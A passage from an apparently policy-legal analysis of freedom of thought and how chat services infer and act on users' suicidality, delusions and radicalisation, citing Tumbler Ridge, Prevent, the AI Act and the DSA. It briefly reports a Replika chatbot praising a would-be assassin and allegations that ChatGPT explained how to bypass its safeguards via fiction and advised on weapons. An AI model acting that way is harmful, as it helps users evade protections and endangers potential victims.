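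Disability rights advocates object more fundamentally to treating an unusual belief as a symptom that others may correct. *Mockutė v. Lithuania* (2018) gives this objection some legal support. A public psychiatric hospital in Vilnius had unlawfully held Neringa Mockutė for 52 days. She practised meditation at a centre linked to the Osho movement, and doctors tried to make her more critical of her religious practice. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 9. It accepted that doctors may need to discuss religion with a patient as part of treatment, but not that they may probe beliefs to "correct" them when there is no clear and imminent risk of dangerous acts.

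The Court also found a violation of Article 8 because a psychiatrist had disclosed information about the adult applicant's health to journalists and to her mother. Alerting a relative whom the user has not chosen may therefore be an intrusion, even when the relative means well.

*Mockutė* has limits as a precedent. The Court applied the tests for a qualified right, and the hospital had confined the applicant. A consumer chatbot that openly disagrees with the man about his television puts no comparable pressure on him. The pressure would be much closer to what she faced if detained patients had to use the chatbot and it reported to their doctors whether they still held a belief.

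Shaheed reports the opposing argument that treatment can restore a person's freedom of thought, for example by ending delusions. But he is concerned that prejudice affects who receives forced treatment. Ethnic minorities in the European Union, Britain and the United States reportedly experience more compulsory admission, seclusion or heavy medication, and a former UN expert on health warned that judgments of "dangerousness" are often based on prejudice rather than evidence. A classifier trained on such judgments could reproduce the same bias.

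UN bodies disagree about whether forced treatment is ever lawful. Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, disability can never justify a loss of liberty, and the committee that monitors the convention rejects psychiatric detention even where the authorities cite danger. The UN Human Rights Committee permits such detention as a last resort, for the shortest appropriate time and with legal safeguards. Shaheed adds that, according to the UN's torture prevention experts, withholding forced treatment can also amount to ill-treatment. A chat company's diagnosis would not be a valid ground for detention under either committee's view.

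### Children and teenagers

A service has to identify teenagers before it can apply special rules to them. Torney and Radesky explain in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that OpenAI predicts users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and that the teen version starts automatically if the system knows or suspects that a user is under 18. An inferred age is personal data, not a thought, and the service uses it to decide how to treat what the user types. Adults misclassified as under 18 can verify their age through an outside company. Bot Mutiny points out that OpenAI has not published how often the system makes this mistake.

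Parents can receive alerts only if they and their teenager both agree to link their accounts; being placed in the teen version is not enough. Reviewers may then notify the parent of a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating, describing the type of concern but including none of the conversation. Parents may also hear about some account closures for violence. As with adults, no category covers psychosis or mania, so a teenager who shares the man's belief about his television would receive a different reply, but that belief alone would not trigger an alert.

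Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts, and ChatGPT notifies the parent if the teenager does so. This gives teenagers some control, but a worried parent may draw conclusions from the unlinking, just as people could from the blank religion box in *Sinan Işık*.

Further tests support the earlier doubts about parental alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reports that testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and none of these conversations produced an alert. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts. OpenAI's help page says that alerts may take a few hours to become active after linking, which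 could explain some of the failures if the testers started at once. The same delay could leave a parent who links accounts because of a crisis that evening without alerts for the first few hours.

OpenAI considers it better to send parents an occasional false alarm than to stay silent. That is reasonable if the parent will help. But if a 15-year-old is distressed about violence at home, or about a sexuality the parents reject, the alert could make matters worse even though it reveals only that self-harm came up. A reviewer should ask whether the operator's staff can withhold an alert or contact a different adult. The statutes that require parental alerts make this question more urgent.

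In its General Comment No. 25 (2021), on children's rights in the digital environment, the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child asks states to stop companies from using emotional analytics, meaning software that analyses people's feelings, to market to children. It also calls for a ban on practices that interfere with children's freedom of thought, and gives "emotional analytics or inference" as an example. The Committee had reason to fear such practices. Shaheed reports that Facebook allegedly claimed its marketing tools could identify when children felt "insecure" or "worthless".

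The passage about inference is better read as targeting inferences that a service uses to manipulate children or restrict their opportunities. Its literal wording could also cover a suicide detector, but the Committee expects states to protect children from self-harm. A detector would still have to meet the general comment's conditions. Digital surveillance of children should not be routine, indiscriminate or secret, and states should consider the least intrusive means available. The Committee warns that monitoring for safety can deter a child from contacting a helpline, and it wants counselling services to be open to children without parental consent.

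Constant screening of every teenager's messages is hard to reconcile with those conditions. A service would do better to explain the screening in words a 13-year-old can follow, limit alerts to serious and current danger, and keep a way to get confidential help without triggering an alert. The general comment is not binding, but the Committee's views carry more weight against an Irish law than a Californian one because Ireland has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child and the United States has not.

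### The student's case

Suppose the student is an adult in Dublin who uses a personal ChatGPT account. The table applies each question, in order, to her remark about disappearing.

| Question | The student's case | A fact that would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the service infer? | Possible suicidal thoughts, with low confidence | She names a method and a time, so little inference is necessary |
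| Thought or expression? | Her words are expression, but an unstated plan is arguably thought | She states the plan, so the qualified rights apply |
| Disclosure, punishment or alteration? | None, if the service asks her or shows a number | The service locks her account until she explains herself |
| Who is acting? | A company, so she relies on legislation | A public university runs the service, or a statute requires the screening |
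| Does the AI Act cover it as emotion recognition? | Probably not, because she types | The service analyses the tremble in her voice |
| Does data protection law allow it? | A reply with no separate record is the easiest to defend; a stored flag needs an exception | She gave explicit consent by enrolling in Trusted Contact |
| Is the response justified? | Yes, for a question and an easily dismissed helpline number | She describes an immediate danger |

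The right response then depends on what she writes next. If she says she meant a week without email, the service should go back to the essay and delete any flag, since it would no longer serve a purpose. If she ignores the question, the service can leave the number on the screen and carry on.

If she says that she has collected pills and intends to take them tonight, human review and an alert to a contact she has chosen both become proportionate. If she has not chosen a contact, the company has no obvious right to tell her mother. It should urge her to call someone, or offer to help her write a message. If she then says that she has swallowed the pills and stops replying, the GDPR's exception for vital interests could cover an emergency call once she is physically unable to consent. The company cannot be sure that she is, but wrongly assuming so would do much less harm now than after her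 first remark. OpenAI's published policy describes no such call for adults, so the law may allow more than the company has said it will do.

### The man's case

The man has stated his belief, so the service only has to infer whether he is ill. Even a sincere report of such a belief is a weak sign of psychosis. McGrath and colleagues (2015) surveyed more than 31,000 people in 18 countries and found that 5.8% had at some time had a psychotic experience, such as hearing a voice that others could not hear. Far fewer people ever develop a psychotic disorder.

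On the orthodox view, the user's words count as expression, although he may also be working out his belief as he types. Either way, a chatbot that openly disagrees with him does not violate his freedom of thought. If a public hospital's chatbot covertly steered him instead, he could bring a claim under Article 9 of the European Convention. *Mockutė* would support his claim if the hospital detained him or made his release depend on what he told the chatbot.

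The AI Act's rules on emotion recognition probably do not cover a user's typed messages, but its ban on harmful manipulation could apply if the model strengthened a user's apparent delusion until he lost his job or savings. A good reply requires only the current conversation, so the company that runs the model can avoid most of its difficulty under the GDPR by not storing a label such as "possible psychosis".

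That reply could follow OpenAI's sample answer about passing aircraft, which also suggests talking to a doctor or a friend. The model could ask whether he is sleeping and whether he feels safe, since his answers matter more than the diagnosis in deciding what should happen next.

Different facts would call for a different response. If he is drafting a novel, the service should help him with it. If he believes that God speaks to him in prayer and his congregation believes the same, the model should not correct him unless he asks. If he has not slept for three nights and is about to drive, it should tell him not to drive. If he believes the television is telling him to kill himself, he should receive the same responses as a suicidal user, and OpenAI may notify any contact he has nominated. If he believes it is telling him to attack his neighbour, OpenAI may close his account and, where it finds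 an imminent and credible risk, report him to the police.

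## Responding to signs of radicalisation or planned violence

A chat service responds to the student to help her. Its response to the teenager who asks about an attacker's manifesto may instead be meant to protect other people, and it could do the teenager lasting harm. The inference may also concern a political or religious belief, which is the most strongly protected kind of thought. The company may report its suspicion to the police, who can search a home, make an arrest or open a file. Because attackers are rare, nearly everyone a detector flags may be harmless.

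### Belief, intention and preparation

"Radicalisation" can mean four things about the teenager: that they hold an extreme view, that they are moving towards one, that they wish somebody harm, or that they are planning a specific attack. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko (2017) treat radical opinion and radical action as separate problems. They estimate that 99% of people with radical ideas never act on them, and note that some people join in political violence without holding such ideas. A service that treats sympathy as the first stage of an attack will therefore be wrong about almost everyone it flags, and will miss attackers who don't hold radical ideas.

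A teenager's extreme view has absolute protection until the teenager expresses it, and after that a state may restrict its expression on limited grounds. Article 20 of the ICCPR even requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites violence, but praise for an attacker's politics in a private chat is unlikely to incite anyone.

Predicting that the teenager is moving towards extremism may be no less intrusive than judging that they already hold extremist beliefs. In both cases, the service has to infer beliefs from what the teenager reads, asks about and seems to like. The prediction is also less reliable, because it adds a forecast to those inferences, and acting on it means intervening while the teenager is still deciding what to think.

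A wish to hurt somebody is still a thought. In *United States v. Valle* (2015), an American appeal court had to separate such wishes from plans. Gilberto Valle, a New York police officer, had talked with strangers online about kidnapping, killing and eating women he knew. Prosecutors accepted that his chats with 21 of 24 people were fantasy but argued that his chats with the other three showed a conspiracy. The court found those chats too similar to the fantasies to support a conviction, and said that fantasising about a crime is not a crime. A jury had seen the same messages and convicted him, so trained reviewers at a chat company may well disagree about such cases too.

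A plan loses its absolute protection when the user states it or starts to carry it out. Britain's Terrorism Act 2006 makes it an offence to do anything in preparation for a terrorist act one intends to commit, which could include asking a chat model for help. Some users tell a chat model enough that it has little to infer. Jaswant Singh Chail told his Replika chatbot that he was an assassin, and the chatbot replied that it was impressed. In December 2021 he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen.

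| Inference | Typical evidence in a chat | Protection | What a state may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding an extreme view | Praise for an attacker's cause | Absolute for an unstated view; qualified for its expression | Argue against the view, and restrict expression such as incitement |
| Moving towards an extreme view | Repeated and increasingly admiring questions | Absolute for the beliefs inferred | Offer support that the person can refuse |
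| Wishing somebody harm | Violent fantasies, or "I wish he were dead" | No punishment for the wish itself; the words are expression | Investigate if there are other signs of danger, and punish threats |
| Planning an attack | A target, a date, a weapon or a request for practical help | Qualified, once the person states the plan or prepares | Search, arrest and prosecute |

The police may investigate an ambiguous message, even one that could never justify a conviction, if the intrusion on privacy is lawful and proportionate.

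### Surveillance and offences that reach back before the act

Shaheed writes that many states base their digital surveillance on the idea that officials can identify "extremist thinking" and intervene before anyone acts on it. He cites reports that China uses biometrics, personal data and surveillance to look for "unhealthy thought" among its population. He also cites claims that people under thorough surveillance change what they read and whom they associate with, and eventually what they think. Refugees may be among those most affected, since survivors of torture or persecution reportedly develop symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress when they learn that somebody is watching them online, even in a safe country.

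His other concern is inchoate offences, which punish conduct before any attack. A law against preparing a bombing is easy to defend, but some terrorism laws let prosecutors convict people without proving a comparably serious act. He quotes a warning that these laws can criminalise "extremist thoughts and belief", and gives the example of laws against accessing online material that might be useful to a terrorist.

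Britain has such a law in section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000. Since 2019, it has covered viewing such material online as well as possessing it, with a maximum sentence of 15 years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the person had a terrorist purpose, but a reasonable excuse, such as journalism or academic research, is a defence. The House of Lords held in 2009 that the material must offer practical assistance, so a manifesto that contains only political argument should fall outside section 58, but one that also explains how the attacker built his weapons may be covered.

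France's Constitutional Council rejected a similar offence twice. In February 2017 it struck down a law against habitually visiting websites that promote terrorism. Parliament quickly passed a new version that also required the visitor to show support for the ideology they expressed. The Council struck that down in December, reasoning that reading such sites and agreeing with them does not prove that someone intends to commit terrorist acts. The Council's approach fits freedom of thought better, because it requires evidence of more than belief.

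A chat company's British reviewer might report a teenager's conversation as a possible offence under section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 without concluding that the teenager is dangerous. The company would then be giving the police evidence of what a child wanted to read.

### Britain's Prevent duty

The Prevent duty, set out in the Counter-Terrorism and Security Act 2015, requires British schools, universities, health services and other public bodies to have "due regard to the need to prevent people from being drawn into terrorism". Staff can refer someone they are worried about, and in England and Wales a panel of local agencies may then offer that person support through a programme called Channel. The duty does not apply to consumer chat companies, but because it applies to schools, a flag from a chat service that a school gives its pupils could lead to a Prevent referral.

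In the year to March 2025, officials in England and Wales received 8,778 referrals to Prevent, the government's counter-radicalisation programme. Channel, the part of Prevent that offers individual support, took on about one in six. Officials identified no ideology in more than half of the referrals. Children aged 11 to 15 were the largest age group.

In *This is the Thought Police*, published in November 2023, Amnesty International called for the government to abolish the Prevent duty. It argued that the concepts of extremism and vulnerability to radicalisation are too vague, that they lead staff to refer people for lawful opinions, and that Muslims in particular censor themselves as a result. The government answers that Prevent protects vulnerable people much as other safeguarding does. It points out that a referral is not an accusation of a crime and that nobody has to accept Channel's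 support.

Channel is voluntary, which is a good answer to the charge of coercion, at least if refusing support has no consequences. The complaint about inference still stands, because staff can refer a pupil without consent and the police help assess the referral. Records may also remain after the suspicion has ended. In 2020 the High Court in London considered the case of a boy who had been referred to Prevent at age 11. The police had closed the case but kept his data for years, and the judge held that continuing to keep it breached data protection law and his right to private life.

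The Southport case strongly supports the government's side. In December 2019 a school referred a 13-year-old, Axel Rudakubana, to Prevent after he looked up school shootings on a school computer. Two more referrals followed, and officials closed all three cases. In July 2024 he murdered three girls at a dance class. A later official review found that staff had closed his case too early and had put too much weight on his lack of a clear ideology. This suggests that officials should pay more attention to signs of violence and less to political belief, which would also be better for freedom of thought. But many curious 13-year-olds could have made the same searches.

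### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then died by suicide. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 others were injured. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, describes the flagged conversations as scenarios involving gun violence.

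The detection system found the account and sent it to human reviewers. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that the company considered telling the police. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) describes its threshold for doing so as an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. Reviewers had found no credible or imminent planning, so OpenAI decided against it and contacted the police only after the shooting.

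A test of imminence can miss an attack that is still months away. The reviewers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June 2025, but the attack came eight months after the ban. A ban also removes the company's best source of information about a person it considers dangerous, unless the person returns. The attacker did open a second ChatGPT account, but OpenAI discovered it only after the police released the attacker's name.

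O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister on 26 February that OpenAI now uses more flexible referral criteria, which do not require a stated target, method and date. Under these criteria, OpenAI would have referred the June account. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The company also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use. Global News asked when the referral criteria had changed but did not get an answer.

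It is unclear whether a referral would have prevented the attack. The police had already visited the household over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. A report about violent conversations might have persuaded them to act, or they might only have filed it. Hindsight also makes it hard to judge the new criteria. O'Leary's letter does not give the number of other accounts that would meet them, and without that number nobody can judge how many harmless users would be reported to the police.

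Later allegations concern ChatGPT's replies. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT had explained how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The magazine did not describe its sources. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) covers a further allegation that ChatGPT gave advice about weapon accessories. If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT should have refused because of what the user asked for, which would not have required inferring the user's beliefs.

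### Canada's response

Canadian law let OpenAI warn the police in an emergency but did not require it to. The federal privacy law for businesses allows them to disclose personal information without consent when an emergency threatens someone's life, health or security. CIPPIC argues that Parliament failed to set clear rules on what AI companies must do when they detect danger. The Logic reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called OpenAI's changes "cold comfort" and wanted federal rules on when companies must contact the police.

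Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that the minister, Evan Solomon, went further in March and asked OpenAI to re-examine every message it had flagged in the past year and consider referring it to the national police. This was only a request, but the state may still share responsibility for the result, as the *Skinner* drug-testing case suggests. It also meant staff would reread old conversations, including those they had already cleared.

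In June the federal government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which does not require companies to report users. The law professor Geist (2026) explains in *Everything All At Once* that companies would instead have to publish the criteria, "if any", they use to decide when to notify the police, and the number and circumstances of their notifications. A later statutory review would recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

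This is a sensible first step, because a reporting duty would make the state responsible for inferences whose error rates nobody has published. The published numbers would be more useful if companies also had to disclose how many referrals turned out to be mistaken, though they would need the police to tell them. Disclosure does not end the monitoring, and Geist (2026) warned in March that finding dangerous users almost inevitably means analysing private prompts and patterns of conversation.

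The bill would also require a chat service to interrupt a conversation if the user expresses an intention to do something that could kill or seriously injure somebody, and then direct the user to crisis support with a human available. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this requirement as almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge. Because the duty depends on the user expressing an intention, it would not apply to the teenager's admiring questions and might not have applied to violent scenarios presented as fiction.

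According to Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an official statement on the bill's effects on constitutional rights, Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects thought, belief, opinion and expression in a single clause, and Parliament may place reasonable limits on Charter rights. Unlike the treaties, the Charter therefore lets a Canadian government try to justify an interference with thought, but Canada is also bound by the ICCPR, which does not allow this.

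The bill is not yet law. It was before a parliamentary committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca expects the committee to consider amendments in the new year (*The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). Tech Times UK reports that British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police (*OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026). The province's attorney general has also asked for changes to the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026).

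### When companies tell the police

OpenAI's flexible criteria make its test of an "imminent" risk less demanding than it sounds. Users can appeal against a ban, but OpenAI doesn't describe any way for them to learn of a referral to law enforcement or correct it. That matters more to a user who was writing fiction than to one who was planning violence.

Other large companies have published broader rules, written for all their services rather than specifically for chat. Google may give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes that doing so can prevent death or serious physical harm. Meta may do so if it believes in good faith that there is an imminent risk of serious injury or death. Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed disclosures that it considers necessary to protect somebody's health or safety. These policies describe what the companies may do, so they reveal little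 about when the companies actually make a report. A reviewer should ask for the internal criteria, the number of referrals and the evidence staff need before making a referral.

American law gives companies a similar choice. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider voluntarily disclose the contents of communications if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires immediate disclosure.

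A case in Seoul shows why it is hard to set a threshold for referring users to the police. In February 2026 the police accused a woman of killing two men with drugged drinks, and alleged that she had asked ChatGPT whether sleeping pills and alcohol could kill a person. The student might ask the same question because she is in danger, and somebody with a new prescription might ask it to stay safe. If the question alone triggered a referral, the police would receive many reports about people who were trying to take their medicine safely.

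### Predicting crime under the AI Act

Article 5(1)(d) is the EU AI Act's most direct restriction on treating beliefs as evidence of future crime. It bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or on a person's personality traits and characteristics to assess or predict the risk that the person will commit a criminal offence. The ban has applied since February 2025. Unlike the Act's rules on emotion recognition, it does not depend on biometric data, so it can cover typed text.

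The ban does not apply to a system that supports a human assessment of somebody's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Adding a human reviewer is therefore not enough to exempt a system. A reviewer who has only a score based on the teenager's age, loneliness and interest in an attacker has no such facts to assess. A typed request for help with a named target is a fact the reviewer can verify.

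The European Commission's guidelines on banned practices give the example of a police force that predicts terrorism from people's age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. Another example is a system that uses children's relationships with other people, and those people's supposed risk, to predict whether the children will commit violence or property crime. A crude radicalisation detector might do something similar. But the ban covers only predictions based "solely" on profiling or personality traits, so a detector that also considers the content of a conversation could fall outside it, at least if the content is evidence of a crime and not just more material for a profile.

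The ban covers private companies only in some circumstances. The Commission applies it to companies that act on behalf of the police and to those legally required to assess the risk of particular crimes, as banks are for money laundering. It excludes companies that profile customers for their ordinary business and safety and assess the risk of crime only incidentally. OpenAI could argue that its detectors enforce its own rules on misuse. This is a reasonable argument for a general misuse classifier, but a weaker one for a tool built to identify future attackers and report them. If a government ordered companies to run such a tool, the ban would be much more likely to apply.

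### The duty to report threats to life

Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online intermediaries, imposes a reporting duty that chat companies may not expect. A hosting service that becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The duty also covers crimes that have not happened yet but are likely to.

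Article 18's threshold is lower in one respect than the one OpenAI used in June 2025, because the crime does not have to be imminent. If a European had written the Tumbler Ridge conversations, OpenAI would have had to consider whether they raised a suspicion that an attack was likely, even if it was not likely soon. Article 18 covers only crimes, so it does not apply to suicide risk.

It is uncertain whether a chatbot is a hosting service. The Act defines hosting as storing information that users provide, at their request. ChatGPT keeps users' past conversations and uploaded files so that they can return to them, which looks like hosting. But users mainly ask for answers, and the model produces half of the stored conversation. The service probably hosts at least the prompts and files it saves for users. The case is weaker for temporary chats that the company retains only for its own safety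 purposes. Officially designating ChatGPT as a large search engine would not settle this, since Article 18 applies to hosting.

Even if Article 18 applies, it does not require a company to search users' conversations. Article 8 forbids governments to require general monitoring by intermediaries, and an explanatory recital states that the Act provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. A company that has read about a likely attack may have to report it, but it cannot use Article 18 to justify screening everyone's conversations for extremism. The wording leaves open whether a company "becomes aware" when a classifier flags a conversation or only when a person reads it. Requiring a person to read it seems preferable, because most automatic reports to the police would be false alarms.

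### Replies meant to draw users away from extremism

There is some evidence that chat models can change entrenched beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But the participants had volunteered for a study, and many of the theories had nothing to do with violence, so the result is only indirect evidence about extremists.

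Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that the methods that most increased political persuasion tended to reduce factual accuracy. A company that trained its model to change extreme views as much as possible might therefore train it to mislead people. Freedom of thought is a further reason to avoid this, because false information undermines users' ability to reason.

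Arguing openly with a user remains lawful persuasion. If the teenager repeats a claim from the manifesto, the model can explain why it is false and describe what the attack did to the victims' families, without deciding whether the teenager believes the claim. A hidden programme that identified sympathisers and gradually adjusted the replies they received would be much harder to defend, because it would fail the tests of consent and concealment and would also need an exception under the GDPR.

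State programmes face a stricter rule. Shaheed found no clear evidence that "deradicalisation" and "re-education" programmes change people's thoughts, and said they must not amount to coercion under Article 18(2) of the ICCPR. A police force could offer the teenager a conversation with a chatbot, but it could not make dropping an investigation depend on the chatbot reporting that the teenager had given up a political opinion. That condition would repeat the main fault of the conversion system in Kang's case.

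Reuters reported in April 2026 that ThroughLine, a New Zealand company that connects AI users with helplines, was developing a tool to direct people who show signs of violent extremism to a specially trained chatbot and to human services. The company was still testing it. When a user has no plan for violence, referral to a person who offers help is preferable to referral to the police. A trial should record how many users accept the referral, how many people the tool approached by mistake, and whether those people stopped discussing politics afterwards. The offer should explain why the user is seeing it and be easy to refuse.

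### The teenager's case

Suppose the teenager is 16, lives in Dublin and uses a personal ChatGPT account. At first the teenager asks admiringly about the attacker's beliefs. The model can explain those beliefs and disagree with them without giving practical details of the attack. Even if the model correctly infers that the teenager sympathises with the attacker, there is nothing to report. Storing a label such as "far-right sympathiser" would be hard to justify under the GDPR. If the Irish police asked for a list of such users, they would come close to inquiring into those users' beliefs.

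Over the next month, the questions become more frequent, and the teenager begins to use the attacker's slogans. The service might now predict a move towards extremism. It can ask what the teenager finds convincing, challenge the answer openly and suggest talking to a trusted adult. The prediction is too weak to justify telling a parent, who may share the attacker's politics or react violently to the teenager's interest in them. If a British school ran the service, the school's Prevent duty would apply. A teacher who knows the teenager should talk to them before anybody considers a referral, and the prediction should not be the only reason for one.

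Then the teenager writes, "I wish somebody would do that at my school." This could be a violent wish, a bad joke or a complaint about bullying. The model should ask directly whether the teenager is thinking of hurting anyone, and offer a crisis line. Human review is now easier to justify, because the possible harm is grave and the message refers to a real place. The reviewer should look for a target, access to weapons or steps towards an attack. If the reviewer finds none of these, a police report would be premature. Many school attackers are suicidal, so the teenager may also be in danger, and the responses for the student could apply too.

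Finally, the teenager names a day, mentions a relative's shotgun and asks which entrance will be busiest. The service should refuse to answer and immediately send the conversation to a reviewer, who should notify the police. The teenager has stated the plan, so freedom of thought no longer prevents the state from acting on it. The AI Act's ban on predicting crime does not apply, because the report to the police rests on specific facts about a possible crime. If ChatGPT is a hosting service, the Digital Services Act requires that report. The police may then have a duty under the right to life to take reasonable steps to protect the pupils.

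The report should contain the teenager's words about the attack and enough context to interpret them. It should leave out weeks of earlier questions about politics unless they help explain the threat. If the police establish that the teenager was writing a play, OpenAI should restore the account and correct or delete the flag, so that the next reviewer does not mistake the script for evidence of an earlier plan.
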